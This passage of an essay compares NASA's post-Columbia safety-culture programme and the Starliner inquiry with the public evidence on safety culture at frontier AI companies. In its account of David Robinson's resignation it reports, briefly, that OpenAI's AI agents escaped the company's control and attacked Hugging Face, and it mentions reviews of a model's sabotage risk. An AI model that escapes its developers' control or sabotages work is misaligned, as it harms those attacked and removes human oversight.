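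Views also differed by rank. Executives rated safety climate at 4.21, while individual contributors, who managed nobody, rated it at 3.89. The gap was wider for organisational support, at 3.82 against 3.07. But individual contributors rated reporting higher than executives did, at 4.08 against 3.72. Perhaps executives knew of incidents that nobody had reported promptly. Or perhaps staff were thinking of the faults they reported every day, like the Norwegian railway workers who praised reporting but kept quiet about colleagues' mistakes.

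### The people who did not answer

More than half of NASA's employees did not take part in the survey, and they may have had the most to say about the fear of speaking up. BST checked for bias and found that respondents resembled the whole workforce in several characteristics of the kind personnel records might contain, and that the last tenth to respond gave much the same answers as the first tenth.

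BST was more worried about the roughly 2.6 per cent of respondents who refused to name the unit they worked in. Their scores were on average 0.25 points lower, and 0.41 lower on management credibility. BST called this a "red flag", since people who hide their unit probably fear the consequences of being identified.

A group this small hardly affects the average. But if everyone who did not respond to the survey held similar views, which is only a guess, the true averages would be about 0.14 points lower than the published ones (0.548 × 0.25). NASA's results would then be weaker, but the same scales would look worst. In BST's surveys of other organisations, the median share who withheld their unit was 8.8 per cent, so by this measure NASA's staff were less afraid than most.

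Contractors' employees were a larger omission. NASA had 45,673 of them, according to Government Executive, and about 18,500 civil servants. Contractors had built the Challenger booster and did much of the daily work on the shuttle. BST's interviewees repeatedly asked whether the assessment covered contractors, whom they called an essential part of NASA's culture.

BST interviewed more than 120 people at headquarters and two space centres, both individually and in groups. More than once, someone stayed behind after a group session to speak privately or left a written note, usually about barriers to communication. This behaviour is better evidence of fear than a score of 3.8, because people kept quiet even in front of consultants who had come to ask about it.

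About 30 extra questions dealt with NASA's particular history. One was, in effect, whether people still worry about something that works but doesn't meet its specification, which is close to asking about the normalisation of deviance. Employees did not firmly agree that people still worry. They gave a similar answer about whether safety came before the schedule. A year after the accident killed seven astronauts, BST thought staff were still unsure of their leaders' "real" intent.

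Meanwhile, NASA's staff were happy with their jobs, and a 2003 government survey had ranked NASA the best federal agency to work for. People can enjoy difficult work with colleagues they respect and still think it unwise to bring their boss bad news.

### Coaching and observing managers

BST judged that NASA's safety climate was already strong, because the Columbia accident had shaken everyone, but that its culture had not caught up. BST thought there was limited time to act. NASA wanted measurable progress within six months and broad changes across the agency within three years, which is fast if assumptions change as slowly as Schein and Guldenmund believe.

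The plan was to change how leaders behaved, starting at the top. In April 2004 BST began coaching the 10 to 15 most senior executives in Washington. For each leader, it planned to interview 8 to 12 people who worked with them and write a report, typically 15 to 25 pages long, on the leader's strengths and failings. The coach and the leader would then agree on what to change.

According to BST's account in ISHN (2005), a magazine for safety managers, observers then watched managers at work at three pilot sites: the Glenn and Stennis centres, and the engineering and mission operations directorates at the Johnson Space Center. The observers told managers when they had used, or missed a chance to use, one of BST's "critical behaviours", which concerned communication, consideration for individuals, consistency and decision-making. A manager might learn that she had closed a discussion without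 asking whether anyone disagreed. Local teams used the anonymous results to work out why managers weren't using some of the behaviours.

Managers also received feedback from their superiors, peers and subordinates, and attended two days of training on biases in judgement, building trust and valuing minority opinions.

The programme resembles Zohar's trials with factory supervisors, but it was more ambitious because it dealt with engineers and senior managers whose decisions could affect a whole mission. Its measurements were weaker in one respect, because NASA's observers watched managers directly instead of asking their staff, and some managers, who had invited the observers, could behave better than usual while being watched.

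NASA's leaders also applied pressure. James Jennings, a senior NASA official, said, "If we can't change the people, we'll change out the people." Dismissal is one of Schein's primary mechanisms for embedding culture, but the threat could easily have backfired, because people at NASA already feared losing their jobs over bad news and the safest response for a sceptical manager was to say that the programme was working.

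### What the repeat survey can show

BST repeated its survey at the pilot sites in September 2004, about five months after work began there. According to ISHN's *NASA's safety culture* (2005), scores improved on every scale at Glenn, Stennis and the two Johnson directorates, and managers' scores rose more than those of other staff. Response rates were higher than in February at most locations. Observers had also seen managers use the critical behaviours in a growing share of cases.

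BST's president, R. Scott Stricoff, said in SpaceNews' *BST project leaders discuss their new NASA report/survey* that NASA's pace of progress was among the best the firm had seen in 25 years.

The survey had no control group, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with BST. In 2004 everyone at NASA was hearing about safety, as the agency prepared to fly the shuttle again and carried out the Columbia board's recommendations. In February, before the coaching began, employees were already saying that things were better than at the time of the accident.

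BST had considered a way to check this, as its plan mentioned repeating the survey at one more centre as a possible control group, but it reported results only for places in the programme. BST could also have run a stepped-wedge trial, like the one planned in Swedish health care, because it intended to bring in the remaining centres in stages from the seventh month onwards. It would only have needed to choose their order by lot and survey every centre at each stage.

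Glenn and Stennis started with unusually low scores. Low scores that are partly due to chance tend to rise towards the average when measured again, even if nothing has changed. This can't explain the whole result, because the Johnson directorates started above average and also improved.

BST was also measuring its own work. Its contract called for measurable improvement in the safety culture within six months and could be worth $10 million, so the firm had a strong interest in finding improvement. This was a problem even if BST was honest, because it chose the questionnaire, designed the programme to improve what the questionnaire measured, and then interpreted the answers. An outside evaluator might have picked a harder test, such as counting the objections engineers raised in flight reviews and recording what managers did about them.

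BST expected managers' scores to rise more than other staff's, since the programme had concentrated on managers. But a larger rise could also be a bad sign, because managers' view of communication might no longer match their staff's. In February, managers and non-managers across NASA had scored upward communication almost identically, at 3.79 and 3.80, and BST had praised managers for understanding how their staff saw things. If managers' scores at a pilot site then rose by 0.4 points and their staff's by 0.1, both groups would have improved, but managers would now rate communication higher than the people whose concerns they needed to hear.

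The repeat survey shows at most that the climate at the pilot sites was better in September than in February. It covered too short a time to reveal much about assumptions, and BST did not claim that the culture change was complete.

### Dissent and the end of the contract

In December 2004 NASA's departing administrator, Sean O'Keefe, called the progress "quite remarkable". John Young, a retiring astronaut who had walked on the moon, disagreed. ISHN's *Perceptions clash on NASA's safety culture* (2004) reports that when Young asked about 100 people gathered in the astronaut office who thought NASA had changed its culture, nobody raised a hand.

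The show of hands was a poor survey because astronauts who disagreed with Young, a revered colleague whose view they probably knew, had to do so in public. The astronaut office was also outside the two Johnson directorates in the pilot programme. Still, astronauts had more at stake than anyone else in whether managers listened, and at least a few should have raised their hands if the reform had been obvious.

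BST's own figures gave some support to the doubters. By February 2005, BST was reporting that a significant part of the workforce at the pilot sites had seen no change, which it considered normal at an early stage.

O'Keefe left that month. In June, Government Executive's *NASA cancels $10 million culture change contract* (2005) reported that NASA would end BST's contract, with the approval of the new administrator, Michael Griffin. The programme was 16 months into a planned three years, and NASA had paid about $4.5 million. A spokesman said the effort to improve the culture would continue, but officials gave no specific reason for ending the contract.

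Griffin may have cancelled the programme because he thought it poor value or preferred other methods, so the cancellation does not show that it had failed. By then headquarters and all ten field centres had been through at least one round of surveys and workshops. But BST had planned to measure progress every year, and the cancellation removed the best chance of finding out whether the early gains would last. Employees who had seen earlier initiatives come and go may also have concluded, reasonably, that this one too depended on a particular administrator.

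The shuttle flew 22 more times before NASA retired it in 2011, and no more crews died. This is weak evidence that the culture improved. Up to and including the Columbia accident, NASA had lost about one shuttle in every 57 flights. At that rate, it would have had a 68 per cent chance of completing 22 flights safely without any improvement. NASA would have needed about 170 safe flights in a row to make luck an unlikely explanation, but the shuttle flew only 135 times in total.

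Inside NASA, people had mixed opinions. About seven years after the accident, a manager who had taken part in the reforms wrote on a NASA blog that safety was stronger and everyone could now stop work over a concern, but that communication needed more work "and probably always will". The manager also noted that investigators had blamed poor communication, management culture and a silent safety organisation after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, and again after Challenger and Columbia. These repeated findings may mean that NASA never learned, or equally that investigators find these faults wherever they look.

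### MIT's alternative

While BST was coaching managers, a NASA-funded group led by the engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out to show that engineers can model, analyse and design a safety culture "just like physical systems" (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005, *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*).

Their method treats safety as a control problem. A safe system must never violate certain constraints, for example that the power must be off whenever someone can reach a high-voltage source. Every level of an organisation, from Congress to the technician, imposes constraints on the level below and needs feedback on whether that level follows them. Accidents happen when constraints are missing, nobody enforces them, or the feedback doesn't get back.

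The researchers built computer models of how these influences affect one another over time. In a simple example, several safe flights make managers more confident, so they cut the safety budget. Inspectors then find fewer faults, which makes managers even more confident. Risk grows throughout, although every figure the managers see improves. Modelling this loop might lead managers to track the number of inspections as well as the number of faults.

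Leveson and colleagues criticised other explanations of NASA's accidents. They argued that Vaughan's theory oversimplified the engineering and gave little practical guidance on how to do better. The criticism about guidance is fair, because engineers on a new spacecraft must accept some departures from the design or it will never fly, and "don't normalise deviance" doesn't help them decide which ones.

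Leveson and colleagues also disagreed with an important part of BST's approach, though without naming the firm. BST had found similar scores at most centres and recommended one consistent programme for the whole agency. Leveson and colleagues held that NASA has no single culture, because each centre, project and engineering discipline has its own, and that a programme that ignores this will fail. Similar average scores on a questionnaire don't show that groups share a culture, because two groups can give the same score for different reasons.

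More fundamentally, they thought a culture would not change unless its surroundings did. If budgets and launch dates push people to take risks, coaching their managers to listen will accomplish little. They were equally doubtful about new rules and organisation charts that leave shared values unchanged, citing the safeguards introduced after Challenger, which had slowly decayed.

This analysis fits NASA's history better than a programme based mainly on managers' behaviour does, but the models were less well tested. The researchers built them knowing about Challenger and Columbia, so reproducing the conditions before those accidents would be weak evidence that the models work. Detecting rising risk in a programme that hadn't yet had an accident would be stronger evidence. The models also need numbers for things like managers' confidence, and surveys may be the only practical source.

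### NASA's later surveys

NASA later ran its own safety culture survey, whose fourth cycle began in October 2018. NASA's *Speaking Up Makes a Difference* describes what the centres did with earlier results. It gives no scores, so outsiders can't compare the results with BST's.

Employees at the Kennedy Space Center scored very high when asked whether they knew how to report a safety concern, but their written comments showed that some were confused about how to do so. "We didn't know it was a problem," said Darcy Miller, a safety engineer at the centre. Kennedy then built a website on how to report concerns and put the instructions at the start of its safety training.

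Other centres responded with newsletters, awards, case studies and more visits by managers. These are sensible uses of a survey, and some probably improved the climate. But most are secondary mechanisms in Schein's sense, and they don't determine what happens when a concern would delay a launch.

### The Starliner test flight

After the shuttle's retirement, NASA paid companies to fly its astronauts. In 2014 it gave contracts to SpaceX and Boeing, whose capsule is called Starliner. After the first uncrewed Starliner test went badly in 2019, NASA announced that it would evaluate Boeing's workplace culture before letting crews fly, but it said less about its own culture.

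Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As it approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers and crew got four of them working again and docked. After weeks of argument, NASA brought the capsule home empty. The two astronauts had expected to be away for eight to ten days, but they returned in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days.

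Wattles (2026) reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that NASA at first let the programme responsible for Starliner investigate itself. NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025 and published the team's report a year later. It accepted the findings, which included "cultural breakdowns", and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category (NASA, 2026).

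The team drew on 66 interviews, with people from senior managers to line engineers, for the organisational part of the inquiry. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) summarises the three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach to the contract left it knowing too little about the spacecraft; Boeing's engineering of the thruster system was inadequate; and the culture of NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which wanted two successful companies, led it to accept greater risk.

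Three of the team's findings are similar to what happened in the shuttle accidents. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed tests, in 2019 and 2022. Investigators of those flights often stopped before they found the underlying cause, and NASA accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without solving the overheating problem. This is very close to what Vaughan described with the O-rings.

Some interviewees also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Rogers Commission had found this reversed burden of proof in 1986, and BST had noticed it in the Columbia investigation. The habit may well be a basic assumption, because it persisted even though the spacecraft, the contractor and most of the people involved had changed by 2024.

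People had again stopped raising concerns. "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed," one person told the independent team investigating the Starliner flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). Others remembered people shouting in meetings.

The clearest sign of an unstated assumption is in a passage quoted in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026). Some interviewees noted that three of the managers in charge had worked on shuttle operations. A damaged shuttle usually had nowhere to wait and no other vehicle to bring its crew home, so managers had to accept the risk of landing it. The interviewees wondered whether these managers still assumed they had to accept that risk in 2024, when the crew was safe on a space station and another company's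 capsule could fetch them. If so, the managers were applying a lesson to Starliner that had been reasonable for the shuttle but no longer held.

That explanation is only a suspicion, and the managers may have had other reasons. Some witnesses thought that managers could succeed only if Starliner flew. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date, which must have worn people down and left little time for unwelcome questions. A manager with no shuttle experience might have behaved the same way under those conditions.

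The inquiry is also limited as evidence because the interviewees were remembering events that had already embarrassed NASA, and the most striking quotations aren't necessarily typical. The team had some survey data, and SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports low ratings for team dynamics and organisational structure, but these describe one troubled mission, not the whole of NASA. The team saw a clash between the programme's commercial culture and NASA's older tradition of technical rigour, which supports the MIT group's view that the agency has several cultures.

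The mission's end is the best evidence that something had improved since Columbia. Engineers outside the programme felt ignored, but they did not give up. Those who felt undervalued included NASA's technical authorities, who check programmes independently in a role that dates from the reforms after Columbia. Senior officials had to intervene to get more data analysed before the decision, and NASA then chose the safer and more humiliating option of bringing the capsule back empty. Another thruster failed during the descent, and losing one more would have killed anyone on board.

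NASA therefore put safety first in the most important decision, though the arguments leading up to it were ugly. The reforms may have given dissenters enough formal power to prevail even where the culture still discouraged them. NASA could also bring the crew home in a SpaceX capsule, an alternative it lacked in 2003, and nobody can tell what the same managers would have decided without it.

This evidence does not settle whether BST's programme worked. The programme ended 19 years before the Starliner flight, and NASA created the Commercial Crew Program after it had finished. At most, the flight shows that any improvements BST made did not protect every later part of NASA.

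Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, promised "leadership accountability" but did not say what it would involve. He also refused to keep announcing launch dates that the programme would miss. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that astronauts will not fly on Starliner before 2028 because it needs further safety redesigns. The delay is better evidence of NASA's priorities than the promise, because it puts safety ahead of schedule. But waiting is also the easier choice after such a public failure, while SpaceX is still flying crews.

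## What is known about culture and climate inside AI companies

Researchers can judge NASA's culture from surveys, interviews and official inquiries. They have much less evidence about frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a validated safety climate survey of such a company's staff, or an independent assessment of its culture. The companies may well survey their employees privately.

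The public evidence consists of statements by people who resigned, an open letter, a marketing firm's survey, ratings by outsiders and some technical reviews. Most of it is about published policy or the perceptions of people who chose to speak, and very little is about what people at these companies take for granted.

### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he helped draft its preparedness framework, a policy on severe risks from its models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He agreed with others who had recently left that AI companies weren't nearly careful enough. But he thought the problem went deeper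 than specific rules or new laws, and wrote that "we need to talk about culture" (quoted in Financial Express).

Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He called this trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "guarantees periodic failures", and reports his view that these failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. He cited several recent incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped the company's control, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

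An invented failure rate illustrates why Robinson expected failures to recur. If each launch has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault that testing misses, the chance of at least one such fault in 12 launches is about 72 per cent (1 − 0.9^12). That risk may be acceptable if the company can repair the damage each time, but not if a single failure could be irreversible, as he feared with AI systems that act without human permission.

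Iterative deployment may rest on a basic assumption in Schein's sense, that somebody will always be able to fix a problem after it appears. The practice itself is not such an assumption, because OpenAI has a name for it and people can argue about it. Robinson came close to describing the underlying assumption when he wrote that the company's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He linked the optimism to people who had succeeded through extreme confidence, which fits Schein's account of how success turns a method into an assumption.

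After only three and a half years, Robinson called himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Most of his colleagues must therefore have joined after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous in late 2022, and have known it only as a success. They may have learned iterative deployment as simply the way to build AI. Or they may have had too little shared history to take much for granted, which would make the practice easier to change than Robinson feared.

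The test suggested for Boeing would also work at AI companies. When an engineer asks to delay a launch until the team has shown that it could undo the worst plausible failure, an observer could note whether colleagues debate the downsides of waiting or are baffled by the request. Records of several such exchanges would be better evidence than one person's summary of a company's attitude, even if that person has watched 12 launches.

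Robinson also said he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If he was right about the pace, it would help explain how an assumption could last among intelligent people who worry about safety, since they would have no time to examine it.

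Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that public use reveals faults no laboratory test would find, and that the nuclear and aviation industries also learned from their accidents. Robinson answered that irreversibly losing control of an AI system would do far more harm than any single reactor meltdown. He also recognised that procedures borrowed from other industries would not be enough, and called for new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is monitoring them.

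### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. A spokesperson said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company added that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

The reply is a statement of espoused values, but it includes a claim about decisions, which outsiders can check. One decision supports that claim. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that in September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Cancelling a launch is expensive, so this is better evidence of OpenAI's enacted priorities than either the essay or the reply.

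Holding back the release is still a single decision, and OpenAI made it at an unusual time. The company had suffered a public failure in July, and industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. NASA's managers also paid more attention to safety in the year after the Columbia accident. OpenAI had not stopped developing stronger systems either. Fortune (2026) reports that the company told journalists it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Holding back a release also can't prevent a failure that happens during testing.

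Decisions made in quieter times would be better evidence of culture. A list of every launch in the past three years, with its planned date, its actual date and any objections from staff, would show whether OpenAI delayed models before the public was watching. Some former employees of AI companies have said they rarely saw this happen, according to Parmy Olson's column in Mint. That might be because managers overruled objections, or because the models seldom gave cause for any.

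### Earlier departures

Robinson acknowledged that resigning from an AI company with a public warning had become a cliché. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human goals), left in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his complaint that the company had put products ahead of safety culture. OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a research team he jointly led, but dissolved the team within a year of announcing it.

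Former staff have also complained about Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, left in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes Sharma's remark about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The remark describes a gap between espoused values and enacted priorities, although Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both of gambling with people's lives.

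Journalists and researchers have sometimes spoken to larger groups. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government, which found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. The article reported that in 2023 the chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to be trying to get round safety processes to save time. If true, this is evidence about one leader's priorities at one time. Most accounts of AI companies rest on far fewer interviews, but a journalist investigating a leadership crisis will look for people who know about it, so those interviewed may not be representative of employees as a whole.

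These accounts span more than two years and come from former employees in different jobs, who broadly agree that speed tends to take priority. Their agreement is some evidence of this, particularly where they describe decisions that others could confirm. But the accounts mostly report perceptions, and several of the former employees had read one another's statements before writing their own.

Dismissals can affect the climate as much as resignations do. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal had described them as alignment and safety researchers, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, objected that outsiders couldn't judge the dismissals without knowing what kind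 of information was involved. Colleagues may not know either. If they think the three leaked trade secrets, they will learn to protect secrets, but they may learn to keep quiet if they think the three were dismissed for passing on a safety concern.

### Favourable accounts and people who stay

Some insiders have described their company's culture warmly. Jarvis summarises an account by a former OpenAI employee who thought people there were sincerely trying to do the right thing. In a bibliography, Gwern lists a 2023 post by Voss, an OpenAI employee, titled "I Feel Safe Expressing Myself to Leadership. I Love This Place".

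Voss's title is direct evidence of one person's perception of upward communication, which should matter to Robinson's critics and supporters alike. The former employee's praise is easier to reconcile with Robinson's criticism, because people can mean well and still assume that they will be able to fix whatever goes wrong. The former employee also wrote that the company "runs on twitter vibes", meaning that public opinion strongly influences its products. A company that follows public reaction so closely may find it natural to learn about problems after release.

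Other employees stay despite serious worries. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about the interviews on SMARTmania, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

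Qureshi describes a writer's long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier AI companies, which come closer to the methods of culture research. The writer calls them "AI ethnographies". When asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost none of the researchers had an answer. They admitted that large numbers of people would lose their jobs, yet they went on building the technology. Schein would have pressed them on this mismatch between what they said and what they did. They may assume that somebody else would build it anyway, or they may like the work. Because the interviews are off the record, other researchers can't check the writer's interpretation.

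### Why the people who speak are not a sample

People who leave, sign letters or leak documents are unrepresentative of employees as a whole, so their accounts can mislead readers about how widespread concern is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 employees and 100 of them think its culture is dangerous. If 5 per cent of these critics and 0.1 per cent of everyone else publish their views, there would be five critical accounts and about one favourable one. With 300 critics, there would be 15 critical accounts and perhaps one favourable one. The published accounts would be overwhelmingly critical in both cases, although the second company has three times as many worried employees.

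Money and legal agreements affect critics' willingness to publish, which makes the number of critical accounts less informative. From at least 2019 until journalists exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested equity. A lack of criticism from those years is therefore weak evidence of a good climate. Money can also make it easier to speak. Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much of its stock they own or have sold.

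Palisade admits a similar bias in its interviews. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams were over-represented. Safety staff may know most about the dangers, but they see when others overrule them and may never hear about a product manager who quietly cancelled a risky feature.

Larger surveys of AI researchers cover their views on AI, not on their employers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers by a team at University College London, and concludes that the existential threat was not a general concern among them. In another survey, by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent harm, but only about a tenth of the people approached took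 part. Even a well-run survey of this kind couldn't show whether engineers at Google DeepMind expect to be thanked or to get into trouble for delaying a launch.

Insiders are most useful for specific facts. A former employee can report that a team had four days to test a model, and a dated email can confirm it, but one person can't establish how common fear is in a company of thousands.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

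On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026).

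The signatories far outnumbered the few who resign, and they still had jobs to lose. But they were not defying their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies had endorsed the letter by the next day. Signing a letter alongside a chief executive does not show that engineers feel able to contradict him.

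The letter is therefore evidence of what many employees think about public policy, but only indirect evidence of the safety climate in their own workplace. An employee might sign because managers ignore safety, or because managers take it seriously enough to encourage everyone to sign.

By one estimate from March 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI alone had more than 11,000 employees. Even if all 1,324 signatories had worked at those four companies, they would have made up only about 12 per cent of the staff. The rest may have disagreed, missed the letter, or agreed but preferred not to sign.

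### A marketing firm's survey

One survey does seem to address upward communication directly. In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a public relations firm, announced that 82 per cent of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 54 per cent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing equity.

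These figures can't be generalised to frontier AI companies unless Movchan shows how many people answered, how it found them, and where they worked. An "AI worker" might train frontier models or add a chatbot to a shopping website. If the agency recruited people by advertising a survey about silence at work, those who had kept silent would have been the most likely to reply.

The question was also much broader than the headline. It asked whether workers had ever kept quiet about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy, which would include someone who once let an exaggerated claim in a sales presentation pass. If a worker had a 2 per cent chance of keeping quiet about a concern in any given week, the chance of doing so at least once in 85 weeks would be 82 per cent (1 − 0.98^85). Many accountants and nurses have probably done the same, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether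 AI workers are unusually reluctant to speak.

The source is another reason for caution. Movchan is a PR firm, so it can use a striking percentage to get press coverage, and it had misled journalists before. Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found that it had pitched stories to them through invented publicists. This doesn't prove the survey false, but the survey is at best a reason for someone else to do a proper one.

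### The AI Safety Index

Outside organisations have assessed AI companies more systematically, mainly by examining what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades them twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts in AI and its governance reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators. The table gives that edition's overall results and its grades for governance, the area that includes whistleblowing (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

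| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The indicators range from tests of models for dangerous capabilities to watermarks on AI-generated content. Only one, on reporting culture and whistleblowing record, directly covers how a company treats people who raise concerns. The institute also sent out a questionnaire with 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. It was answered by companies, not their employees, and five of the nine companies replied. The index therefore measures published policy and some observable conduct, but contains hardly any evidence about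 employees' perceptions.

Meta's whistleblowing policy received reasonable scores for quality, but the reviewers thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They advised Meta to "align culture with policy". Employees who see their company pursue a critic will probably give that more weight than the policy when deciding whether to report something.

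The grades are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. If one of the seven reviewers had given Google DeepMind an A instead of a C throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.29, enough to overtake OpenAI. The index also rewards openness and agreement with campaigners, so a secretive company with careful engineers could get a worse grade than it deserved. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

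The institute itself warns that public commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did.

Those decisions may reflect an industry-wide belief that a company achieves nothing by stopping unless its rivals stop too. The belief may be correct, since a less careful rival could take the lead. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate the problem and could stop unilaterally. For now, people still state and dispute this belief, so it doesn't meet Schein's description of a basic assumption. It could become one if new employees hear it from all their colleagues and never hear the objection.

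### Counting safety staff

A company's spending and staffing are better evidence of its enacted priorities than its policies are. When AI companies declined to say how many people worked on safety, Olson asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai for an estimate. The firm estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 people working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent, were full-time safety staff (Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, March 2026).

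Glass.ai estimated the number of safety staff from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted broadly, including safety fellows on temporary contracts, people paid for finding bugs, and staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" if they seemed to work on safety. It will still have missed people whose profiles contain little detail. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none gave its own figure. Anthropic said that the count of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams.

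If Glass.ai found only a third of the safety staff, the true share would be about 10 per cent. Whether that is high or low depends on what these people do and what they can stop. The NTSB criticised Uber for having no safety department, so a separate team has value, but even a large one may achieve little if it can't delay a launch. Safety specialists spread across product teams may hear about problems sooner, but they may also report to the managers whose deadlines they threaten, as NASA's safety offices depended on the programmes they checked.

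The share of computing power a company devotes to safety research would probably reveal more than a headcount. In the favourable account of OpenAI that Jarvis summarised, the cost of computing was the main influence on engineering priorities. When computing time is scarce, a company that gives it to safety researchers must take it from people who want to build products. OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent would therefore have been unusually easy to check if the company had published the figures.

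### What METR has seen from inside

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has had more access than organisations that rely on public documents. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report (METR, 2026). Around the same time, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Both exercises examined the behaviour of AI systems and the safeguards around them, not the perceptions of staff.

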